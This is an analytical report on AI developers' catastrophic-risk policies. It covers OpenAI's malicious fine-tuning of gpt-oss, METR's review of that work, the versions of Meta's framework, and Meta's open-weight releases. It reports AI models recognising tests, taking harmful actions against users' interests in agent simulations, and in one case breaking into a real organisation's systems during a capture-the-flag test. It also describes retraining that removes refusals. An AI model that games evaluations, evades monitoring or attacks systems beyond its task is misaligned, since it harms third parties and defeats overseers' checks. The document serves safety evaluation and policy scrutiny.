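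OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. It thought this would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, because hundreds of failed attacks would attract attention. But it accepted that this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working offline, for example one searching open-source code for flaws. This exception is fairly important because running gpt-oss is cheap, nobody can see the failed attempts, and the attacker needs only one success. However, the attacker must recognise that success, which is easier in a challenge with a hidden string than in most real software.

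### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training system. OpenAI had separately found that the unmodified model was below High in all three areas of the framework. It also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

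Wallace and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to make the final decision about risk, which OpenAI reaches through a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. The first version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said the results contributed to the decision to release. The abstract of the later conference version instead says the results led OpenAI's researchers to believe the net new harm from release was limited.

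### What the outside reviewers saw and changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio; Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has helped build tests of AI hacking; and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

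METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had joined the process when OpenAI had preliminary results only for a retrained o4-mini. The draft, the description of the training tasks and the test transcripts that METR first received all came from that stage. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, so METR could influence their method, which is more useful than reviewing finished work. But METR checked the gpt-oss results mainly by reading the published paper, and its account does not mention any transcripts from gpt-oss.

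OpenAI also limited the scope of METR's recommendations. They had to concern catastrophic risk and either better elicitation or additional tests, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendations | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed faults that had inflated the scores, then retested all models |
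| Train on biology data that is closer to ProtocolQA | Added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data |
| Show how scores change with more computing or more attempts | Published plots for the tacit knowledge test and for capture-the-flag challenges |
| State what money, skill and data the attacker has | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from inability | Reported results for a version with only the refusals removed |
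| Give clear criteria for High, and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA adds, but did not publish criteria |

Three of the six concern ProtocolQA because, as METR reasonably argued, a model's rating might depend on its score on that one test. OpenAI had found that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of its four existing biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, and METR described o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added in response to the reviewers, eased the problem somewhat by providing a second test of a similar skill, and o3 scored below the expert baseline on it too.

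METR was least satisfied about the criteria. When METR raised them again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning that it had fixed them before seeing the results. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored 28% on ProtocolQA, but not what score would have stopped the release. METR suggested that developers could at least show their thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of tests.

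METR counted eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented, although it also wrote that, according to the model card, nine were. OpenAI adopted most of the advice on elicitation but only two of the six proposals for additional tests.

Across all three reviewers, OpenAI reported acting on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. It explained why it had declined the other three:

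- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to use best-of-N scaffolding, in which a model produces several attempts and the system keeps the best, on every test. OpenAI had tried similar methods on some tests and expected little from repeating the rest.
- A reviewer wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it gave a signal that no other test did, and removing it would have left a major gap.
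- A reviewer wanted it to estimate how well an open model could fill in where a closed model refuses. OpenAI answered that closed models hardly ever refuse its harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little about genuinely malicious tasks.

METR considered all six of its urgent items at least partly addressed, so these three probably came from the other reviewers. OpenAI's second answer is convincing, because without ProtocolQA a model like o3 might have appeared to pass every expert baseline. The third is weaker, because if the stand-in questions are too harmless to provoke refusals, that is a reason to test the combination on more realistic tasks. An attacker could well use a strong closed model for the harmless parts of a project and gpt-oss for the rest.

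METR said its review did not cover gpt-oss's overall capabilities, whether OpenAI's thresholds were the right ones, or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or the possibility that a well-meaning company would retrain the model heavily for biology and publish the result. Others could then start from a much stronger model than the one OpenAI tested.

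METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reported that these terms did not change its conclusions, but that it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The cut is small, but it concerns threshold criteria, the issue METR was least satisfied with. The passage compared the draft and final versions of the paper on those criteria, and OpenAI considers drafts confidential.

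### Was it really the worst case?

"Worst case" is too strong if taken literally, and Wallace and colleagues listed many of the reasons themselves. Their training data was fairly small and left out important skills. For example, the hacking set covered cryptography puzzles well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agent software was basic, while other researchers had improved performance by letting a model delegate work to helper agents and keep better track of its progress. They also did not try specialised hacking software or combine gpt-oss with other models.

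OpenAI could reply that no test can cover everything. Its stated standard, a "reasonable range" of malicious changes, is more modest than the paper's title. It also points out that a novice could not have assembled some of its biology datasets, so the experiment probably overstates what a novice could do alone. The extra methods it tried for improving the model's hacking ability all produced small gains, which is some evidence that it had already achieved most of the possible improvement.

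This reply is strong if someone retrains gpt-oss with the methods of August 2025, but weaker if they do it later. The weights don't change after release, but agent software, training methods and the models used to generate training data can all improve. Better agent software might reduce the failures that OpenAI saw in the hacking tests, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Within a few months, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 76%, and in December OpenAI warned that its coming models were likely to reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. These scores don't measure what gpt-oss could achieve, but they suggest that a test of elicitation can go out of date within months. Outside researchers who have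 since retrained gpt-oss can check this more directly.

Better methods would have to improve gpt-oss a great deal before it reached High capability in hacking. The model did not solve an easy simulated network in any of 30 trials, so it is far from automating attacks on well-defended companies, and a few extra points on capture-the-flag challenges would not change that. In biology, it needed to improve only at troubleshooting to reach High, and a better source of protocol data might help with that.

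The comparison with o3 has a similar weakness in biology. OpenAI reasoned that o3 is below High and that the retrained gpt-oss is generally no better than o3, so gpt-oss is below High too. This reasoning would fail if o3 were actually just above the High threshold. Google made the same inference from Gemini to Gemma, though OpenAI applied it to a retrained model and published the results for both models.

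The comparison with o3 is more complicated if OpenAI's judgment of o3 depended partly on safeguards. Wallace and colleagues mention available safeguards as part of how OpenAI judges risk, and o3's server-side safeguards do not carry over to gpt-oss. The test scores are still comparable, and the retrained gpt-oss scored 11 and 6.5 points below o3 on the two protocol tests. OpenAI can fairly say that this leaves some margin even if it rated o3 slightly too generously.

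OpenAI did not retrain the model for the framework's third area, AI self-improvement. It tested only the released version and the version without refusals. A model is rated High in this area if it would help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Wallace and colleagues argued that gpt-oss was clearly below this level and that a little more training would not change that, because the original training already included many software and research tasks.

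The scores partly support this. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% and o3 69.1%. When OpenAI asked models to reproduce code changes its own staff had made, gpt-oss scored two points below o4-mini. Skipping this area was a sensible use of limited time, since someone who wants to speed up AI research would normally choose a stronger model. But OpenAI only predicted that retraining would add little here, while it measured the effect of retraining for biology and hacking.

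Wallace and colleagues did not expect this kind of result to last. They warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and that a series of releases could reach it through small steps, none of which looked alarming on its own. They called for research into making dangerous retraining much harder and for investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber threats.

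## What did Meta's outcome-based thresholds require?

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, having promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to say which risks it would consider intolerable. Under the framework, Meta started from the disasters it wanted to prevent and asked whether a model would help cause one (Meta, 2025). OpenAI, by contrast, retrained gpt-oss and measured how dangerous it became.

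The 2025 framework barred Meta from releasing a model that gave people significant help towards a catastrophe. The April 2026 version has more specific tests but allows Meta to deploy such a model with safeguards. That condition is hard to apply to open weights because people can remove the safeguards.

### From an outcome to a risk rating

Meta gave two reasons for starting with outcomes. First, the same ability can be useful or harmful, so a threshold based on ability alone could block harmless models. Second, abilities change quickly, while the disasters Meta wanted to prevent stay much the same.

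An outcome had to meet four criteria to be included:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least part of it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can already cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill, using existing tools and resources.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly stop it once it starts.

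Three of the six qualifying outcomes involved computers: automated break-ins at well-protected companies, automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on a scale that causes widespread economic damage. The other three involved chemical and biological weapons, ranging from people with little skill acquiring known weapons to experts making new biological ones.

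For the break-in outcome, the method worked like this:

1. **Name the outcome.** An AI system carries out a complete attack on a large company that follows best security practice, with fully patched software and multi-factor login.
2. **Model the threat scenario.** The system enters the network, finds sensitive data, gains wider permissions and moves between machines. It then steals trade secrets or holds the company to ransom. It does this quickly, or for much less than criminals charge for such services on the black market.
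3. **List the enabling capabilities.** Meta's example is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at the level of a professional.
4. **Test for them.** If the model does badly, Meta carries on training it and watches how its abilities develop. If it does well, Meta investigates whether the model could carry out the scenario or significantly help someone who was trying to.
5. **Assign a rating.** A model that gives no significant help is moderate, and Meta can release it. A model that gives significant help without enabling the whole scenario is high, and Meta keeps it within a core research team unless it can reduce the risk to moderate. A model that would "uniquely enable" the scenario is critical if Meta cannot mitigate the risk, and Meta stops developing it.

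Meta could lower a critical rating. If a model completed a scenario, Meta would pause and look for other barriers to the real outcome. Suppose a model broke into a simulated network, but a real company's security staff would have noticed within an hour. Meta could add a scenario in which the model had to evade the staff, and then lower the model's rating to high, which would still have ruled out release. This is reasonable in principle, since simulations leave things out, but it also let Meta change the threshold after seeing the result.

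### How demanding was "uniquely enable"?

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, meaning that the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this test is very demanding. If two companies each built a model that could run the whole attack, neither model would be essential, because an attacker could use the other one. The Center for AI Policy raised this problem when the framework came out, and also asked whether a model would count if a small group of human experts could do the same thing.

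Under the table of thresholds, a model only had to provide "significant uplift" to be rated high, which was enough to block its release. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta set a higher bar, saying it defined its thresholds by whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario. Its 2026 change log also describes "uniquely enable" as the old primary standard for both high and critical, so it is unclear which bar Meta would have applied to a borderline release.

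Even the lower threshold was hard to meet. Meta's initial tests checked whether all the enabling capabilities for a scenario were present. The Center for AI Policy objected that a model could greatly help with one important step without triggering safeguards. Meta reasoned that an attack fails if any essential step remains impossible. That is true if the model works alone, but human attackers can do some of the steps themselves. A criminal gang that already knows how to negotiate ransoms and launder money may only need help getting into the network.

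The framework might not have covered many open-weight models. According to its introduction, it applied to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but its glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, an open-weight model slightly behind the best closed models would have been exempt, and open models have usually been behind.

### How Meta weighed benefits

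Meta said it would consider risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical risk level. But it had ruled out releasing high-risk models, so benefits mattered mainly in decisions about releasing moderate-risk ones. They could also influence which safeguards Meta chose, since it wanted to reduce risks without losing the benefits.

Meta argued that access to advanced models clearly helps scientific research, but that the value of this help is extremely hard to measure. Even a measurable economic gain, it said, requires a subjective judgment about its importance to society. Meta offered no formula for weighing these benefits. It also counted openness as a safety benefit, because outsiders can examine a published model and help improve the tests.

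This account of a difficult judgment is candid, but an outsider cannot tell from it how much benefit would justify how much risk. The 2026 version repeats most of the passage on benefits, but its transparency section omits Meta's 2025 statement that it intended to keep releasing models openly.

### The evidence for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before the framework existed. Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models already described two uplift studies, experiments that compare what people can do with and without a model.

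The hacking study had 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Meta found no significant improvement in either group.

In the chemical and biological study, pairs of people with little or moderate relevant training had six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had a Llama 3 model with search and programming tools. Experts scored the plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. Meta again found no significant uplift.

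These studies are more informative than multiple-choice tests because they measured what people achieved with the model. But a study with 31 people in each group can easily miss a modest effect, and someone who can write a plan may still be unable to make a weapon. Meta did not publish the teams' scores or say how many teams took part in the weapons study. It also did not report an uplift study of a version retrained to help attackers, so the results are weak evidence of what a determined group could do with the weights.

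Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after the framework, with less public evidence. Meta wrote in the model card that it had run expert-designed tests for chemical and biological risks. It also wrote that it had tested whether the models could automate cyberattacks and exploit security flaws, and had concluded that they did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. The card included no scores for these tests, no uplift study and no rating on the framework's scale. Llama 4 may well have been moderate risk, but readers could not verify that from what Meta published.

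### What version 2 changed

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the second version of the policy. Meta called it significantly updated and more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the next day. The company said the standards applied to all its frontier deployments, open or closed.

| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
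| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | No significant help towards a threat scenario: release | Could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario: deploy |
| High | Significant help, but does not enable the scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute: deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: continue only with sufficient safeguards |

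A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a "material factor", even if it is not essential. Both of the equally dangerous models in the example could now be rated high. This is an improvement because a model's rating no longer depends on whether another model is equally dangerous.

However, Meta softened the consequences of a bad rating, replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" and "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations". Under the 2025 version, Meta also had to try to reduce the risk to moderate, so the change is smaller than it looks. But under the new wording, deployment with safeguards is the normal response to a high rating. How much this restricts the release of an open-weight model depends on which safeguards Meta would accept.

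Meta also changed the outcomes. The break-in scenario used to require an attack on a company with state-of-the-art security. The target now needs only the security typical for its type, which makes the scenario easier to achieve, but the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

### The 75% trigger for hacking tests

The most precise new threshold is for hacking. Meta starts with "simple" capture-the-flag challenges, which have a single target, few defences and a short solution. These can still be hard for people, since Meta's examples include some from Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks taken from competitions.

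Meta scores the model by pass@10, the same measure as OpenAI's pass@12 but with ten attempts, and gives it no hints. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 13% chance per attempt has a pass@10 of about 75%. Testers usually make more than ten attempts and calculate the score from the results. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the standard estimate is:

$$\text{pass@}10 = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{10}}{\binom{n}{10}}$$

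The fraction is the share of all possible groups of ten attempts that contain no success. For example, two successes in 20 attempts give a pass@10 of 76%.

If a model scores below 75% in every category of simple challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower for hacking and does not need to run harder tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. These tests might require the model to break into a network of several machines or exploit a serious flaw in a large body of real code. Meta would confirm the high rating if, for example, the model completed at least one realistic corporate-network attack within ten attempts and without setting off an alert.

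A 75% trigger is fairly cautious for an initial test, since a model can reach it while failing most individual attempts. But ten attempts may be too few for an open-weight model, because nobody limits how often an attacker runs it. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a pass@10 of only 40%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is over 99%. Real attempts are not fully independent, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss, so the true figure would probably be lower. Meta could partly address the limit of ten attempts by also reporting how the score rises with more.

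### Loss of control

The 2025 framework covered only people misusing a model. Version 2 adds loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could significantly affect the world, and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

Meta focused on two failures that many of the possible disasters would depend on, rather than trying to list the disasters themselves. The first is that developers can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment. For example, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. The second is that developers can no longer monitor the model in use, which might happen if it disables its monitoring software.

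A model goes on to harder tests if it passes any of several checkpoints. These include consistently completing software tasks that take a professional at least two hours, and carrying out a side task with a competing goal while still doing its main task well. The harder tests assess whether the model could do the research of a senior Meta engineer, or evade monitoring while appearing to follow the rules.

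Meta tests what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Its two example limits for models that pass certain checkpoints are at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. These limits are loose for a model that will act without close supervision, and they mean less for a model that others can retrain.

### How Meta tests open-weight models

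Version 2 has a rule for open-weight releases and for services that let customers retrain a model. When Meta checks its safeguards, it must also consider adversaries who can change the model's behaviour through further training. When it measures dangerous capabilities, it must train the model in the risky domain to estimate an upper bound on what the model could do. This test is similar to OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss and goes well beyond anything in Google's reports on Gemma.

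Such an experiment, like OpenAI's test, cannot establish a true upper bound. Meta, unlike OpenAI, does not say how much money or data the imagined attacker has, and it does not say how long its own team must keep trying.

The rule has a gap because a smaller open-weight model can easily fall outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI". According to Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a republished copy of Meta's model card, Meta's small open-weight model Muse Glimmer was not "Frontier AI" because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, Meta's closed model. Version 2 counts a model as frontier if Meta trained it with at least $10^{26}$ operations, or if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. A model also counts if it is likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute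 to a catastrophe.

Meta assessed Muse Glimmer anyway, as a precaution. On six tests of biology, chemistry and laboratory problem-solving, it scored between 1.7 and 17.4 percentage points below Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model. Meta also ran its own tests of the obstacles that real attackers face, and rated the model's risk moderate or lower. For hacking and loss of control, it inferred the same rating because Muse Glimmer was broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0.

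That inference has the same weakness as Google's inference from Gemini to Gemma. Under Meta's rules, a hacking rating applies to a type of deployment, and tests after fine-tuning are required only for open weights or a retraining service. Muse Spark 1.0 was closed, so its rating might not show what an attacker could do by retraining even a weaker model. The Muse Glimmer card does not mention training the model in hacking or biology for the risk tests. The gap in capability between the two models may have been large enough to make up for this, but Meta did not show that it was.

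### Can refusals make an open model safe?

The rule about retraining is hard to reconcile with Meta's criteria for chemical and biological safeguards. If a model is above the moderate level, Meta requires evidence that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. Meta's example criteria use BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could support biological weapons development. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of adversarial attacks, such as prompts designed to trick it. A model could therefore meet these criteria while giving unsafe answers to 20% of plain requests and 60% of requests under attack.

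Suppose Meta trains an open-weight candidate in biology and finds that it could substantially contribute to a weapons scenario. Meta rates it high risk and adds safety training, after which the model refuses 95% of plain requests and 70% of those made under attack. It easily meets the example criteria. But anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to comply, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta says it may raise the refusal threshold for riskier deployments, but even a 100% refusal rate would not prevent such retraining.

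The most sensible reading is that an open-weight model's risk must be moderate or lower even after Meta has trained the model in the risky domain, and without counting its refusals. The BioTIER criteria would then not affect its release, because they apply only to models above that level. Meta's requirement that safeguards withstand realistic attackers supports this reading, since attackers can retrain a model whose weights are open.

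Meta does not explicitly rule out using refusals to lower an open-weight model's risk rating. For chemical and biological risks, it mostly describes refusals and systems that block dangerous answers. The framework has no test for deciding whether to accept more durable protections, such as filtering the training data. Meta could resolve most of the ambiguity by adding a sentence saying that refusal scores do not count towards a decision to release open weights.

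### Which criticisms did version 2 answer?

The Center for AI Policy criticised the 2025 framework for covering only misuse, even though many people expected AI agents to become a major trend that year. Meta had said it wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes rather than spread its efforts across theoretical risks. The new section on loss of control largely answers the Center's criticism, although Meta calls its threat models in that area immature.

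Version 2 only partly answers the complaint that the thresholds were vague. In 2025, Meta argued that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to give definitive numbers for uplift, so it relied on expert deliberation and approval by senior staff. It has since published numbers for hacking, refusals and honesty. But "material factor" is almost as vague as "significant uplift", and Meta gives no chemical or biological capability score at which a model becomes high risk. It also withholds the detailed steps in its threat scenarios for security reasons, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests cover the right steps.

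In 2025, an outcome met the "net new" condition only if people could not already cause it with existing tools and resources. A more serious problem with this condition was that, if those tools included AI models, each dangerous release could make the next one look more acceptable. Version 2 changes the test to whether people could cause the outcome without access to general-purpose AI. The hacking scenarios now have a similar baseline of what attackers could do without frontier AI.

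Meta did not make the same change to its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group still has access to existing AI models. Suppose 20% of novices complete a laboratory task using only the internet, 45% with an existing model, and 50% with Meta's new one. The study would report an uplift of five percentage points, although the new model raises the success rate by 30 points over the internet alone. Five points is a fair measure of what Meta's release would add, but it is little help in judging whether the model could substantially contribute to an outcome, which is the test in version 2.

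The Center for AI Policy also argued that self-governance was not enough, since nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its promises. Version 2 names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people responsible, and protects employees who report violations. Meta also promises to prepare a preparedness report for each frontier release, covering the test results, methods and reasons for its decision, and to update the report if a closed model later becomes open. These commitments make it easier to notice if Meta breaks its rules, but Meta's executives still decide whether a model passes.

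### A third name

By October 2026 Meta had renamed the policy the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It announced on 15 October that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open under the framework and that the model met the thresholds for release. The Muse Glimmer card had used the previous name in August. Meta did not mention any change to the thresholds or the retraining rule in the announcement, so the new name alone is not evidence that the policy became stricter or looser. In version 2, Meta had promised to justify any modification and record it in a change log.

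The announcement also did not say whether Muse Spark Open's risk was moderate or lower before Meta added safeguards, or only afterwards. If only afterwards, the case for release would depend on safeguards that people can remove.

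## Why did Meta close its best model and then publish weights again?

Meta kept its first Muse model closed in April 2026 and published the weights of a later version, Muse Spark Open, in October. By then it had stronger models, which it kept closed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said that safety would make the company more careful about openness, and Meta's tests of the first Muse Spark gave it good reason to keep the weights private. But Meta also had commercial reasons. Muse Spark Open was more capable than the first Muse Spark, and Meta did not explain in the announcement what had made publishing its weights safe.

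### What Zuckerberg said in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, Zuckerberg published a letter in favour of open models. He argued that if everyone has access to similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors with less in check. Open models would therefore be "safer than the alternatives", in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*

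This argument is strongest where attackers and defenders use the same tool and the side that can run it more has an advantage. A bank could run an open model thousands of times on its own software and fix the flaws before a criminal finds them. But a small organisation that takes months to install a security update would gain much less. The argument is weaker still for biological weapons, because defenders need vaccines, tests and hospitals, which take a long time to produce however much computing power a government has.

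Zuckerberg also had reasons that had little to do with misuse. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that open models would stop a small number of companies from holding all the power. He thought competition was so close that opening any one model would not give away a massive advantage. He also argued that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, according to the July 2025 article *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*.

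He did allow for an exception. Fortune reported that he said on a podcast in 2024 that opening a model might not be safe if AI capabilities changed significantly.

This exception became much more prominent a year later. In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg set out a plan for "personal superintelligence", AI beyond human ability that each person could direct towards their own goals. He wanted to share its benefits as broadly as possible, but warned of "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", Fortune reported. He also said Meta would keep opening some of its work.

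The letter was consistent with what he had said on the podcast, so it was less of a reversal than it looked. But Meta had been trying to make its open Llama models as good as the best closed ones, and after the letter developers could no longer assume that it would publish its best model.

### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, and *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it as the first in a new family of models. People could use it through Meta AI, the company's assistant, but outside developers did not even get an API, which would have let their software send requests to the model.

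Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model's chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The high rating meant Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a weapons scenario. Meta had not shown that anyone could build a weapon with the model's help, but it reported direct evidence of capabilities that could help people acquire, produce or release harmful agents. It also said the model was substantially better than human experts at some kinds of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

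On ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, Muse Spark scored 87.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 77.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.9%. The retrained gpt-oss had scored only 28% in OpenAI's tests, but Meta and OpenAI may have run different forms of ProtocolQA.

Meta also tested the model on "bottlenecks", the difficult steps in acquiring, producing and using a chemical or biological weapon. It compared Muse Spark with three open models, which it did not name.

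| Bottleneck test (score, %) | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did about as well as Muse Spark on two of the three tests, so some of this capability was already public in April.

Meta rated Muse Spark's hacking risk as moderate or lower. The model solved 65.4% of the Cybench challenges on a single attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%. Muse Spark also failed all ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test. Meta based the rating mainly on this lack of skill, but also cited the model's refusals and a system that monitors for misuse.

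The rating for loss of control was also moderate or lower, but by a smaller margin. In simulations that test whether an AI agent will act against its users' interests, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, just under the 50% that Meta's framework gives as an example limit, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta investigated and found that recognising tests had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities.

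### Why Meta could host the model but not safely publish it

Meta lowered the chemical and biological risk rating with several safeguards. Its system refuses dangerous requests, detects and deters people who persistently try to misuse it, and looks for worrying patterns in a user's long-term activity. If Meta published the weights, it could no longer detect misuse or follow a user's activity, and an attacker could train the refusals away. The risk would return to roughly its level before safeguards. Meta had rated that level as high, and the framework does not allow deployment of a high-risk model.

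The refusal scores don't change this. Meta reported that its system refused 98.0% of requests in BioTIER, a set of questions about biological weapons, well above the 80% the framework gives as an example. But it tested the complete Meta AI system, including protections that would have stayed on its servers if it had released the weights. In a more general test, an AI attacker that could adapt over several messages got the model itself to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time. Human testers also found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

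An open release might have been riskier than the rating before safeguards suggests. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. It ran some tests on a "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to behave safely. OpenAI similarly removed gpt-oss's refusals, but it also trained the model further in biology and hacking.

Meta also put off fully assessing one of its three chemical and biological outcomes, the development of novel biological weapons by highly skilled people. It considered the other two more relevant to an assistant without an API, and said a future deployment could trigger the full assessment. Publishing the weights would surely have been such a deployment, since experts could then run the model privately and connect it to any software.

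The moderate rating applied only to Muse Spark's use in Meta AI. Meta promised further reports if it deployed the model in substantially different contexts or released versions with different risks. So although the April results are a strong argument against publishing Muse Spark's weights, they are not a formal judgment on an open release.

### Was the reason safety or money?

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reportedly said that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release. Without his exact words, it is hard to know whether he meant, for example, that the model was dangerous, that few people could afford to run it, or that it wasn't finished. The safety report is better evidence that Meta had a real safety concern. Wang knew about that concern, since the chief AI officer was one of the two key decision-makers on the model's risk ratings. But he was also responsible for making Meta's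 AI competitive, so his view was not disinterested.

Several commercial explanations are also plausible, and the most direct is revenue. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* pointed out that a company has more control over how it makes money from a closed model. If Meta published the weights, other companies could host the same model and compete on price. In July 2026 Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available to outside developers through an API, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. The API release fits the revenue explanation, although it came three months after Meta closed the first version.

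Meta had also spent heavily on catching up. *Life After Llama* describes how, in June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, brought in Wang, and then recruited researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Shareholders would reasonably expect a return on that. The cost of training Muse Spark is harder to judge. Meta said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power, Fortune (2026) reported, but it could have used the savings to make a stronger model.

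The reception of Llama 4 probably mattered too, at least indirectly. Critics alleged that its training data had included benchmark answers, which would have made its scores misleading, and Meta then reorganised its AI labs. The reception helps explain why Meta wanted a new team and a new name, but it is a weaker explanation for closing the model, because Meta could have followed a disappointing open model with a better open one. Many developers had built projects on Llama, and the closed release worried some of them.

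Rivals can also build on an open model or use distillation to train their own from it. In 2024, Zuckerberg played down what competitors would gain. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta had reason to share their concern, but the article presents Meta's new open strategy as an attempt to set itself apart from them.

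The safety explanation is the best documented, because Meta published the test results behind it. But that doesn't show that safety was the deciding reason. Meta would probably have closed Muse Spark in April if it cared only about catastrophic risk, and might well have done so if it cared only about revenue. Its later decisions are more informative, because it opened a stronger model in the same line.

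### The promise of August 2026

Meta's later safety assessments were no more reassuring about what its models could do. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), published in June about another version of the model, again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. In July, Meta also could not rule out high hacking risk from Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards.

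On 5 August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a real organisation's systems. The model was meant to be solving a capture-the-flag challenge, but a misconfiguration had given it internet access. In a letter to Zuckerberg, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta contains its models, how quickly it detects unusual behaviour, and who authorises weaker safeguards during tests. The break-in shows that, with its guardrails lowered, the model could attack a real target without a person directing it, but not that it could defeat a well-protected company.

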